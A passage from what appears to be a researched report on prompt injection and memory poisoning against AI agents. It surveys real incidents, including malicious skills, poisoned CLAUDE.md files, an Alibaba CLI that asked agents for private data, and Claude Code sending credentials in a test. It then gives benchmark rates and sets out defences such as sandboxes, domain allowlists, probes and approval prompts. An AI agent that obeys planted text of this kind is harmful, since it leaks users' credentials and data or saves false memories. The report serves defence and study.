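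All 31 were real businesses, and one sold security products. Several were in health or finance, where a biased recommendation could do serious damage. Microsoft traced the practice to free tools, including a ready-made software package, whose promoters say they make AI cite a website more often.

Microsoft does not report how often the prompts worked. It notes that their effect varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce some previously reported behaviour in its own Copilot. Its example of a finance chief who commits millions to a supplier on a poisoned recommendation is hypothetical. A company can use Microsoft's published searches to find employees who clicked such a link, but it would have to check each employee's stored memories to learn whether the assistant saved anything. If an assistant did save the entry, the effect would probably depend on the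 model, as it did with the planted credit-card rule in the tests by Gadgil and colleagues.

Alibaba Cloud, a Chinese cloud provider, tried to get information out of agents without planting anything in their memory. A developer reported on a Chinese forum that the company's official command-line tool had begun to return errors containing instructions for the AI agent running it. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) lists what they asked for, including:

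- the computer's login name and public IP address, and the email address recorded in the developer's code history;
- the name and model of the agent;
- the address of the project's code repository;
- the agent's task, its instructions and the tools it could use.

The developer's cloud queries did not require any of this. The developer checked the connection's security certificate and concluded that the responses came from Alibaba Cloud, not from someone tampering with the traffic. The responses appeared only when a request carried the official tool's exact identifier. One other forum user could not reproduce them.

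On 2 December 2026 Alibaba Cloud confirmed that it had sent the prompts. It said that frequent calls from an agent had triggered an anti-abuse control, and that the questions were meant to distinguish suspicious automated traffic from normal use. It said it would use the answers only for security. It promised to stop delivering such measures as prompts and to act only on conclusive evidence of malicious use.

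The explanation does not fully fit the developer's report that a single request was enough to produce the prompt, although an earlier hour of heavy use may have marked the developer's account in some way. The developer sent nothing, and there is no evidence that any other agent did. Alibaba Cloud has not disclosed whether it received any data. Whatever its purpose, this was an observed attempt to extract private data through an agent. It came from a supplier whose tool the developer had chosen to install, so a harness that treated only strangers' text as untrusted would have let the instructions through.

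### Observed attempts through skills and packages

An attacker who gets a user to install a skill doesn't have to persuade a model to save anything, because the skill is already part of the agent's stored state. In February, the security company Snyk (2026) scanned 3,984 skills from two public marketplaces, including ClawHub, where OpenClaw's users get their skills. Human reviewers confirmed malicious content in 76 of them. Publishing a skill on ClawHub required only a text file and a GitHub account at least a week old.

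Snyk's headline gives much larger numbers, with "prompt injection in 36%" of skills and 1,467 malicious payloads. According to the body of the report, 1,467 skills had a security flaw of any severity, such as a password left in the text by mistake. Snyk's scanner detected prompt injection in 2.6% of the skills on ClawHub.

All of the confirmed malicious skills contained ordinary malicious code, and 91% also used prompt injection. Snyk warns that such skills can poison the agent's memory and advises owners to check SOUL.md and MEMORY.md for changes, but it does not report how many skills changed these files.

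VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection (Part II)* (2026) documents two skills that changed what an agent loads. One, devinism, was presented as a religion for AIs, and its installer added reminders to SOUL.md and AGENTS.md. Both files load automatically, so the reminders could keep influencing the agent after its owner deleted the skill. The other, wake-up, added a file that told the agent to contact an outside server every four hours for new instructions.

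It is not clear that either author meant harm. Devinism's author described it as a "benign memetic virus", and VirusTotal thought wake-up looked like an art project or a social experiment. *ClawdPwned*, an audit of 2,556 OpenClaw skills, judged 49 to be likely malicious. It included what seems to be the same wake-up skill among them because the skill poisons the agent's memory. These are observed cases of skills built to alter stored state, but they are weaker evidence that criminals use the technique.

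The 49 skills in *ClawdPwned* and the 76 in Snyk's scan each make up about 1.9% of the skills examined. Unit 42 cites a much higher estimate from Bitdefender, which found malicious content in about 17% of the skills it analysed from the platform's first weeks. Neither percentage measures how many users installed a malicious skill. Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* reports nearly 100 installations of one malicious skill, which shows that users were exposed but not what happened on their computers.

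ClawHub responded to the February reports by adding two automatic scanners, one of them VirusTotal's. Unit 42 still found five malicious skills that the marketplace had not blocked between February and May 2026, and OpenClaw deleted them after Unit 42 reported them. One posed as a financial adviser. Each time the agent used it, the skill fetched a list of products from its publisher's server and instructed the agent to recommend them through links that earned the publisher a commission. The publisher could change the recommendations without changing the skill, so a reviewer could not tell from the skill's text what it would recommend later.

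The TrapDoor campaign of May 2026 targeted the instruction files of coding agents. Expert Insights' *TrapDoor Crypto Stealer Targets AI Developers in Coordinated Campaign* (2026) reports that the security company Socket found more than 34 malicious packages, in over 384 versions, across public libraries of JavaScript, Python and Rust code. The packages posed as developer tools and security scanners. The campaign also planted altered CLAUDE.md files and their equivalents for the coding assistant Cursor. An agent that later worked on an affected project could load the attacker's text as the project's own guidance.

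According to Notebookcheck, the packages collected cryptocurrency wallets, login keys and cloud credentials, and the JavaScript versions tested whether stolen credentials still worked. Socket took a median of five minutes and 27 seconds to detect a package. Fast detection limits how many people install a package, but removing it from the library would not delete an instruction file already copied into somebody's project.

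The OECD's *TrapDoor Malware Exploits AI Coding Assistants to Steal Crypto and Credentials* (2026), another AI-generated summary, states that the campaign caused significant harm but gives no number of victims. Even a confirmed theft would not show that the poisoned instruction files worked, because the packages' ordinary code could steal the same credentials without an AI agent.

### Confirmed harm

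In none of these cases have investigators traced a publicly identified victim's loss to a poisoned memory or instruction file. Brodt and colleagues do include one real financial loss, from November 2024, when someone got an AI agent called Freysa to transfer about $47,000 from a cryptocurrency wallet it controlled. The attacker wrote to the agent directly and nothing persisted, so the case involved neither indirect prompt injection nor memory poisoning. Freysa was a public game in which people paid to attempt this, and the money was the prize.

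The lack of confirmed victims is only weak evidence that these attacks are rare, because victims see few signs of poisoned memory or of the leaks from Copilot and Rovo.

Vendors also decide what counts as a security problem and what to disclose. OpenAI classified false memories as a model safety issue, Google rated them a low risk, and Anthropic considered the Claude Code attack largely the user's responsibility. A count of officially recognised vulnerabilities could miss all three cases.

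Security companies have an incentive to overstate the danger. Unit 42's reports recommend Palo Alto Networks products, Snyk's promotes its own scanner, and Microsoft's explains how to search for poisoned links with Microsoft Defender. Outsiders can check many of the technical findings by reading the skills and packages, but it is harder to check claims about how widespread the danger is.

No source gives a rate of successful attacks per user. Microsoft counted prompts, Snyk counted skills and Socket counted packages, so their figures measure what attackers produced. Calculating a rate would also require knowing how many people's agents encountered the planted text, how often the agents stored it, and how often it then changed the agents' behavior. The companies that run the assistants are best placed to collect those figures because memory writes and tool calls pass through their systems.

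## How well do models and detectors resist on their own?

To help an agent recognise malicious text, developers train the model to ignore instructions in tool results, and they add warnings to its prompt. Some also run classifiers, which are separate programs that screen text before the model acts on it, or probes, which look for signs of an attack in the model's internal activity. All of these methods depend on judging a piece of text, and even one that is right almost every time can misjudge an email. A rule that the harness enforces outside the model applies whatever the model concludes.

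### Training against an automated attacker

*GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model that OpenAI built to attack its other models, so that the company could fix their weaknesses before wide release. OpenAI built it partly because its latest models already scored so well on the usual tests that the tests no longer revealed much.

OpenAI trained GPT-Red through self-play, in which a model improves by competing repeatedly, and rewarded it for finding successful attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives results from August 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks, in which the user tries to override higher-priority instructions. In OpenAI's tests of indirect injection, the average attack success rate was 3.77% for Sol; for two other versions of GPT-5.6, Terra and Luna, it was 3.32% and 2.94%.

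For Sol, the indirect rate is about 75 times the direct one. An email assistant with an honest user faces indirect attacks, so a figure such as "99.99% resistant" is of little use if it refers to direct attacks. The 0.05% figure may also make the model look more resistant than it is if OpenAI trained the model on GPT-Red's attacks, because a different attacker might find weaknesses that GPT-Red missed.

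### Figures for recent models

Developers report their own tests in system cards, long documents they publish with a new model. The Decoder and Digital Applied (2026) give results from Anthropic's cards, including the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5. For OpenAI's models, the figures come from Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026) and from *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), an article by the German IT company ctsd.

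| Model | Test | Attack success rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, after 15 attempts | 2.8% | The Decoder |
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding, with attacks that adapt to the target, 200 attempts per scenario | 0.41% | Digital Applied |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's benchmark, after 15 attempts | 2.0% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser agents, 129 scenarios | 0% | The Decoder |
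| GPT-6 Sol | Indirect injection, 97.13% robustness | 2.87% | Cross |
| GPT-6 Astra | Indirect injection through content such as PDFs, emails and web pages | 8.5% of scenarios | ctsd |

These figures are for earlier versions of the current models. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out on 17 November. The table has no figure for Google's Gemini 4.

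The rows can't be read as a ranking because a model's rate varies between tests. Opus 5 has rates of 0% and 2.0% in the table, and ctsd reports a third, 4.8%, compared with 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra. Small gaps may mean little even on the same test. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards against misuse, yet Gray Swan's benchmark gave 2.8% for one and 2.6% for the other.

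Comparisons over time on the same test are more informative, and they show progress. On Gray Swan's benchmark, the rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. In the coding test, it fell from 2.09% for Opus 4.8 to 0.41% for Fable 5.

An agent's task can matter more than the model it runs. According to VentureBeat, an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment failed in all 200 attempts, even without extra safeguards. When the same model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the attack had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. These results are unusually useful because they separate the model's own resistance from the effect of the safeguards.

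### How often assistants stored false memories

A model that resists an immediate attack may still save the attacker's text for later. *Hidden in Memory* (May 2026) measured this with 700 pairs of a realistic document and a false memory about the user. The documents included news articles, legal filings and code. Of the false memories, 500 concerned the user's preferences, beliefs or similar matters. The other 200 were meant to change how an agent used its tools, for example by recording that the user always wanted exported files uploaded to a certain address.

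The researchers compared a simple attack from earlier work with a reusable text optimised by automated search. An attack counted as successful only if the stored memory kept the attacker's meaning, as judged by another language model. In the first three columns of results, the assistant saved memories itself by calling a tool. In the last column, a separate memory manager monitored the conversation and selected what to save.

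| False memories stored (%) | Preferences, simple attack | Preferences, optimised attack | Actions, optimised attack | Preferences, optimised attack, separate manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3.0 | 99.4 | 97.0 | 80.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.2 | 99.8 | 91.5 | 75.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0 | 64.2 | 6.5 | 13.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.4 | 88.6 | 67.0 | 54.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 62.8 | 95.0 | 81.0 | 78.8 |
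| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 79.0 | 96.2 | 88.5 | 86.4 |

GPT-5.5 would have seemed very resistant if it had been tested with only the simple attack, but the optimised text succeeded almost every time. A low success rate is therefore weak evidence of resistance unless the attack was strong.

The separate manager stored fewer false memories with every model. It selects what to save, as does Mem0, which had the lowest storage rate in MemoryDojo.

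Part of the resistance came from the harness. GPT-5.5 stored far fewer false memories when the researchers gave it the document format, memory tool and trust labels of a Claude-style or Gemini-style product. Sonnet 4.6 remained fairly resistant to the action memories even in more permissive set-ups, which suggests its training also helped.

The researchers then tried 25 of their successful attacks by hand on the public websites of three assistants. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory in 24 cases, and Kimi saved it in 22. These results show that the attacks carried over to real products, but they can't be used to estimate how often a new attack would succeed, because the researchers chose only attacks that had already worked.

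In the tests of action memories, when the later task was related to the false memory, the agent stored, retrieved and acted on it in 3% to 66% of tests, depending on the model. When the task was unrelated, the rate was at most 5%.

### Warnings in the prompt

*Hidden in Memory* also tested several warnings in the model's prompt. One was a plain rule against forming memories from instructions in outside content, and another was a version of that rule that an automated process had refined against attacks. A third put markers around outside content, with a strict reminder not to save anything from inside them, and a fourth combined the markers with the plain rule.

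Each defence was tested against the original attack and against an adapted version optimised with knowledge of that defence. Each cell gives the share of false preference memories stored under the original attack, then under the adapted one.

| Model (%) | Plain rule | Refined rule | Markers | Markers and plain rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 96.8 / 93.2 | 0 / 2.6 | 69.6 / 84.0 | 16.0 / 26.4 |
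| GPT-5.5 | 94.6 / 90.4 | 1.2 / 15.2 | 4.6 / 4.8 | 1.8 / 2.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.0 / 6.6 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 86.6 / 98.8 | 6.2 / 64.6 | 4.8 / 3.2 | 3.4 / 3.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 89.4 / 96.6 | 0.4 / 25.2 | 78.8 / 67.4 | 68.2 / 56.4 |

The plain rule stopped every attack on Gemini 3.1 Pro but barely helped GPT-5.5. Markers protected GPT-5.5 well, but GPT-5.4 still stored most of the false memories when they were used. Developers therefore can't assume that a warning that works on one model will work on another, and would need to retest it whenever they change models.

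With the refined rule, Kimi's storage rate was 6.2% under the original attack and 64.6% under the adapted one. In other cases, including Sonnet 4.6 with the plain rule, the adapted attack did worse than the original. An attacker could use whichever worked better, so the higher rate in each cell is more realistic, and a better search might raise it further.

Under both the plain and refined rules, the models still saved things when a user asked them to directly, but that is the easiest case. Malicious entries are harder to tell from legitimate ones when a user asks an agent to remember whatever matters in a document, which is how many people would use such a memory.

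In *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (September 2026), Huang, Zhang and Jia found that placing a safety reminder before and after the user's request cut malicious writes by 12 to 77 percentage points, depending on the agent and file type. Once memory was poisoned, however, the reminder barely reduced later leaks. Agents that refuse a planted rule but leave it stored have a similar weakness.

### Scanners and probes

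A classifier or scanner can check a document before the agent reads it. *Hidden in Memory* tested separate language models as scanners that tried to find and remove the malicious passage. The best one, Gemma 4 26B, scored above 0.96 out of 1 for locating the passage.

A scanner does only one job and has no mailbox or tools to misuse. But it still reads the attacker's text, and an attacker who knows about it can look for wording it misses. Microsoft's classifier failed this way in EchoLeak.

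A probe examines a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. The researchers ran harmless and malicious documents through a model, averaged the activations at a given layer and trained a small classifier to tell the two groups apart. They used models whose weights are public, such as Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6. A company that rents a model over the internet usually cannot see its activations, so it would depend on the developer to run a probe.

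The researchers measured separation with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen malicious document gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The best single-layer probes reached 0.93 to 0.99, depending on the model, and 125 training documents were enough to exceed 0.95.

A probe trained on one model does not work directly on another, because each model represents information in its own way. A simple method of putting two models' activations on common axes gave an AUROC of 0.48 to 0.54, about chance. Rotating one model's activations to match the other's raised it to between 0.74 and 0.85 for nearly all pairs of models, compared with 0.77 to 0.88 for probes trained on the target model itself.

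The transfer results suggest that different models react to these attacks in partly similar ways. These results are less useful for defence, since training a new probe on 125 documents is easier than adapting an old one that performs worse.

Even a detector with an AUROC of 0.99 can raise too many false alarms. A detector that catches 95% of malicious documents and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones can have an AUROC of about 0.99. If one document in 10,000 is malicious, a company that processes a million documents will have about 100 malicious ones, and the detector will catch about 95 of them. It will also flag about 50,000 harmless documents, more than 500 for every malicious one it catches.

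The company could raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, but it would miss more attacks. It could also use the alarm to trigger a mild response, such as blocking memory writes for that session, instead of asking a person to review each document.

A probe of this kind also detects malicious text but doesn't predict whether the model will obey it. In a limited set of tests, GPT-OSS-20B attended noticeably to the malicious passages but never stored the false memory, so an alarm would have correctly flagged the text even though the attack failed.

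### Retries and averages

An attacker who fails can try again. If each try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent, the probability that at least one of n tries succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

The term (1 − p)^n is the probability that every try fails. With p = 1% and n = 100,

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 1 − 0.37 = 0.63

A model that resists 99% of attacks has about a 63% chance of failing at least once in 100 independent attempts. The meaning of a published rate therefore depends on what it counts. If Fable 5's 0.41% in the coding test were the share of individual attempts that succeeded, 200 independent attempts would have a 56% chance of at least one success. If it were the share of scenarios in which any of the 200 attempts succeeded, the model would be far safer.

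Opus 5 had no failures in 129 browser scenarios, but its true failure rate could still be above zero. If the scenarios are treated as independent trials, a model with a true failure rate of 1% would pass all 129 about 27% of the time.

Real attempts are not independent, though, so the formula can be badly wrong. An average success rate of 1% could mean that an attack works on every target once in 100 tries, or that it always works on one target in 100 and never on the rest. In the second case, retrying against the same target achieves nothing. Sending the same email 100 times is closer to this case, because a model that ignored it once will probably ignore it again.

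Attacks on Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% of the time with 200. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the rate would have passed 78.6% by the eighth attempt, so some scenarios were much harder to attack than others.

Attempts can also depend on each other in ways that help the attacker. An attacker who learns from each failure can improve the next attempt, so p rises during the attack. A stranger who emails an assistant gets little feedback but can practise on a similar agent, as Piet and colleagues assume. The stranger might then send the victim's agent only the attempt that worked on the similar one.

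An attacker who doesn't care who the victim is can also spread the attempts over many people. If 1% of 10,000 assistants would obey an email, sending it to all of them yields 100 successes on average, whether or not the outcomes are independent.

### What layered defences add

A defence doesn't have to be perfect to be worth having. Suppose a model obeys 1% of malicious emails and a scanner in front of it misses 10%. If their mistakes are independent, 0.1% of malicious emails succeed. The scanner lowers the chance of at least one success in 100 tries from 63% to about 10%, and raises the number of tries an attacker needs for an even chance from 69 to 693.

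Failed attempts also leave evidence. A scanner that catches 90% of malicious emails would flag about 90 of those 100, which gives the company time to block the sender, warn its staff and look for any emails that got through. To avoid this, an attacker has to send fewer emails or spend more effort on each.

However, two layers rarely fail independently. Text that looks like a normal business request to the model may also look normal to the scanner, especially if both are language models with similar training. In the Opus 4.6 test, safeguards reduced the attack success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%, but the attacker was still more likely than not to succeed. EchoLeak also got past several layers in one attack.

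How much the extra effort matters depends on the attacker. Someone sending the same email to thousands of strangers may give up or move on to people with weaker assistants. Someone who wants one company's merger documents has reason to make several hundred attempts, and can make most of them on a private copy of the agent, where no scanner will report them.

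## How can outbound channels be narrowed?

A control in the harness or the network can stop a leak even after an attacker has hijacked the model, which a rule in the prompt can't do reliably.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise from February 2026 in which a researcher tricked a colleague into pasting a ready-made prompt into Claude Code. Among ordinary setup steps, the prompt asked the agent to read the user's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Because the request came from the user, defences that compare an action with the user's wishes could not detect the attack. Blocking the outgoing connection would have stopped the leak no matter who wrote the instruction.

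OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) makes a similar case by comparing an agent to a customer-service worker who can issue refunds. The employer expects some customers to lie, so its software caps the refunds. Filtering out malicious emails is harder than setting a cap, because the filter has to detect a lie, often without the necessary context. In 2025, outside researchers reported an attack on ChatGPT that read like a normal message about restructuring and worked half the time in testing.

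### Removing one of the three conditions

The simplest control is to remove one part of Willison's trifecta. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a design rule. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have at most two of these properties in a session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy input;
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

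Property C is broader than Willison's outbound channel because it also includes actions such as deleting files. An agent that needs all three properties should not run on its own. Meta requires human approval or another reliable check.

Meta gives the example of an email bot. A bot with B and C reads only mail from trusted senders, so a stranger's instructions never reach it. A bot with A and C reads any mail but has no real data to leak, as in a test environment. A bot with A and B reads the whole inbox but can send only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft.

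In the last case the bot still sends mail, so the protection depends on how reliable the recipient list or the person checking is. Meta acknowledges that a design can follow the rule and still fail because a user confirms a warning without reading it. It also expects the rule to suit some popular uses poorly, such as background work where stopping for approval is disruptive.

An agent can change configuration partway through a session. For example, it can browse the web first and then lose its ability to communicate externally when it opens internal systems. It can't safely regain that ability while the web text and the private data are both in its context. Starting a new session solves this only if no untrusted text returns through memory.

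### Sandboxes and destination lists

A network sandbox limits which servers an agent's programs can contact. In Claude Code, the operating system blocks shell commands from reaching the network except through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that relays their traffic. The proxy checks each server's name against a list of permitted domains, which starts empty. If a command needs a domain that isn't on the list, the user or an automated check decides whether to allow it.

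The sandbox should also stop leaks through domain-name lookups, the channel used in SalesBleed. According to Anthropic's documentation, the proxy looks up a name only after confirming that the list allows it, and commands can't send UDP traffic, which most lookups use.

Limits on files matter too. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that an agent with no network limits could send out any login key it can read, while one with no file limits could alter the system to escape the sandbox and regain network access. By default, sandboxed commands can read most of the computer, including files that hold credentials, but the user can block access to these files.

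Sandboxing can save users work. In Anthropic's internal use, it cut permission prompts by 84%, because commands that stay inside the sandbox don't need individual approval.

However, the sandbox covers only shell commands. Claude Code's web tools and any MCP servers on the same machine run outside it, so the sandbox's domain list doesn't limit them. An administrator who relied on that list alone would leave a gap like the one in Rovo, where turning off web search did not turn off page retrieval.

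The sandbox is also off by default. If a component it requires is missing, Claude Code normally runs commands without the sandbox. A command that fails inside the sandbox may also run again outside it, usually after the user or a classifier approves. Administrators can make the sandbox compulsory, stop Claude Code from starting without it, forbid retries outside it and lock the list of allowed domains.

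Those stricter settings break some legitimate work. Docker, a common tool for packaging software, doesn't work in the sandbox, and neither do most database drivers. A developer can exempt these tools, but they then run with the user's full access. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but "high-maintenance", because each new capability needs configuring.

### When a permitted service passes the data on

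The main weakness of a destination list is that a permitted service may pass data to outsiders. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own files. Willison (2026) notes in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* that Cowork can contact only certain domains by default. One of them is Anthropic's own programming interface, which Cowork needs to work.

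PromptArmor found that a malicious file could make Claude upload the user's documents to that address under the attacker's account. The proxy let the files through because their destination was permitted, and the attacker could then collect them from Anthropic.

Anthropic now describes each entry on the list as a "capability grant", because permitting a domain permits every function available there. It had previously thought of the list as a filter on destinations. To fix the problem, it added a second proxy that accepts only requests carrying the virtual machine's own session token. The check had to be inside the machine because Anthropic's servers cannot distinguish a request from Cowork from any other customer's request.

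The same weakness affects any permitted site where anyone can open an account. Anthropic warns that allowing a broad domain such as github.com can let data leak. Many trusted sites also forward visitors to other addresses, so a check on the first domain can miss the final one. EchoLeak and the image attack in ReLeak both used a Microsoft service this way.

A safer rule specifies the account and the operation as well as the service. When Claude Code runs in Anthropic's cloud, a proxy checks that each attempt to publish code goes to the configured branch of the right repository. But somebody has to write and maintain such a check for every service, and the new code can have bugs. In Anthropic's experience, standard isolation software was dependable, but its own custom proxy failed.

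### Links and images

The most direct way to stop leaks through images is not to load them. In 2024 GitHub fixed a leak in Copilot Chat by blocking images from untrusted domains (Willison, in *GitHub Copilot Chat*). This has little effect on a coding assistant's usefulness, because its answers rarely need outside images, but it relies on another list of trusted domains.

An agent that can only write chat messages can still leak data through web requests, because other software may load the links the agent posts. Slack and Discord, for example, fetch any posted link to show a preview (Willison, 2024, *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks*). A developer whose app posts to Slack can turn off previews for its messages.

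OpenAI checks the whole address instead of the domain. Its *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that a separate crawler, which has no access to users' conversations, records public web addresses. Before ChatGPT loads an address by itself, software looks for that exact address in the crawler's index. ChatGPT loads the address if it is there; otherwise, the agent has to try another site or the user sees a warning.

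The reasoning is that an address that was already public is unlikely to contain something from a private conversation. If an attacker adds the user's data to an address, the result would normally be new, so it would fail the check even on a trusted domain. OpenAI applies the same mechanism, called Safe Url, to searches and page visits in its Deep Research feature. When Safe Url detects that information from the conversation would reach a third party, it either shows the user that information and asks for confirmation or blocks the request.

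This check doesn't make the page trustworthy. The agent's choice of page can also reveal information, for example when it opens a public article about a rare disease. The check could hinder an email assistant considerably, because personal links such as invitations, parcel-tracking pages and shared documents are unlikely to be in a public index. OpenAI warns that frequent warnings teach people to click through them.

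### Recipients and credentials

The harness can also restrict who receives a message, but it has to pass that restriction on to the software that sends the message. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user allows an agent to send one summary to Alice. The system records this permission correctly but then gives the agent a credential that permits sending mail in general. The mail service checks only that the credential is valid, so it would also deliver the summary to Bob.

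Zhou and Zhang express the requirement as

α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧

P is the policy the user approved, and M(P) is the set of credentials and rules that implement it. E gives all the effects those controls would allow, α translates those effects into the policy's terms, and ⟦P⟧ is everything the policy permits. The condition means that the software must not allow anything the user didn't approve. The general credential fails this test because it allows delivery to Bob. A system that blocks all mail passes the test but does no useful work.

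To apply the test, the harness needs an accurate description of what each tool does. Zhou and Zhang suggest "effect contracts", which would list the data a tool may send and who may receive it. A contract for a calendar tool could record that adding a guest also emails them the meeting's description. If an update made the tool send data somewhere new, its contract would have to change, and the system would have to check the user's permission again.

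Credentials can be limited in time as well as scope. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends short-lived credentials, each tied to a task and a service, and advises companies to use longer-lived ones outside the model's context. Claude Code's sandbox can give commands a placeholder instead of a real credential. The sandbox's proxy inserts the real value only in requests to approved hosts, so an attacker who stole the placeholder couldn't log in with it. This feature needs extra configuration, and on Macs it blocks credential files entirely, so tools that rely on them stop working in the sandbox.

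These measures protect the credential better than they protect the data. An agent with valid permission to read a mailbox can still leak its contents through another channel. Credential expiry limits how long a hijacked agent can keep reading, but nobody can recall an email that has already arrived. Cancelling a credential may not stop work already under way, so a company responding to a leak has to cancel the credential and stop that work too.

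### Asking a person

Human approval can help because the user may know things that no rule covers, such as whether a new address belongs to their accountant, but it works only if the user pays attention. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later reported 97%. Those rates don't prove that users are careless, since most requests are probably harmless.

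Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and, in each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. If people judged outgoing emails equally badly, requiring their approval would stop about one leak in seven.

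An automated check called auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published these results when it made auto mode the default for many customers, so it had an interest in the comparison. The testers were also not risking their own data. In a separate injection test that Anthropic commissioned, no attack succeeded with auto mode on. However, only 0.09% succeeded against its latest models without safeguards, so the test could show little benefit.

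People may find an email easier to judge than a shell command. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked people without a software background to supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, described in plain language. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, although no attacker was involved. Participants who had to approve or reject each action allowed 40.3% of the excess ones. They objected more when the exposure was obvious, allowing 88.2% of unrequested calls to the airport but only 20.6% of public posts about the user's travel.

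Yan also tested standing rules. Participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money and sending information. The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but also the share of excess actions blocked, from 59.6% to 39.6%. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the excess actions they were asked about. The comparison is slightly weakened because Yan recruited some participants later for this group alone.

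Fewer approval prompts help only if the important ones remain and people can understand them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of the reports, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. A useful approval prompt for an email would show the recipient, the full text and any attachments.

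*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) studies approvals that are each tied to one specific effect. It reports that agents completed all 97 of AgentDojo's harmless tasks, with an average of 0.75 approval prompts per task. The approvers were simulated, so the result doesn't measure how much the prompts would tire people. Limiting repeated requests gave an attacker fewer chances, but an imperfect approver could still wrongly allow one of the remaining requests.

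Broader approvals interrupt the user less often but remove later checks. A user who permits sending for a whole session has approved messages that the agent hasn't written yet. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cautions that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a deadline instead of trust, so software shouldn't treat it as a reason to expand an agent's permissions.

### Vendors' settings

Lockdown Mode, the strictest setting in ChatGPT, is optional. OpenAI's help page says it is for people and organisations with sensitive data. It limits web browsing to stored copies of pages and restricts images in answers. It also disables Deep Research, agent mode, file downloads and network access for code that ChatGPT writes in its Canvas editor. OpenAI separately labels some features in ChatGPT, Codex and its Atlas browser as "Elevated Risk".

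Lockdown Mode doesn't change memory or affect Codex's network access. On personal accounts, it blocks live connections to outside services, and changes made through them, when they conflict with its protections. In company workspaces, administrators decide which connected apps remain available. OpenAI advises them to enable actions that write data only if they can confirm that an attacker wouldn't see the result. Even in this mode, malicious text in an uploaded file can still distort an answer.

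Anthropic relies more on automated review. Since August 2026, auto mode has been the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, while the sandbox remains a separate setting. The automated review is designed never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination. To do so, a user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

Microsoft (2025) lists three ways to limit the damage from an injection: blocking known leak methods in code, asking users for consent, and controlling access to data. ReLeak later got past controls that block known leak methods in code. GitHub's Copilot CLI, a command-line coding agent, lets users allow or deny particular tools.

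Google's Gemini CLI also asks the user for approval when the agent needs a specific extra permission, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). The user makes the final decision, so approval fatigue can weaken this safeguard too.

### An assistant that answers strangers

An email assistant is harder to restrict than a coding agent because the stranger it is supposed to answer may be the attacker. If the harness lets the assistant reply only to the sender, it can't forward the mailbox to a third party, but it can still put private data in its reply to an attacker.

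The table applies each control to an assistant that would otherwise read everything and send freely.

| Restriction | What the assistant can still do | What it can no longer do | How data could still leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read mail only from known senders | Summarise and answer known contacts' mail | Deal with new customers or other strangers | An attacker takes over a contact's account |
| Handle each stranger's email without access to other private data | Acknowledge it or answer from public information | Use earlier correspondence or the calendar | The reply repeats private details from that email |
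| Send only to a fixed list | Forward invoices to the accountant | Reply to strangers | Someone on the list passes the data on |
| Reply only to the sender | Answer strangers using the whole inbox | Forward mail or copy in a colleague | The reply gives the attacker private data |
| Load no links or images | Read, search and answer mail as text | Check a tracking page or open a shared document | The message itself contains the data |
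| Ask before each send | Everything, while the user is available | Reply overnight | The user approves a bad message |

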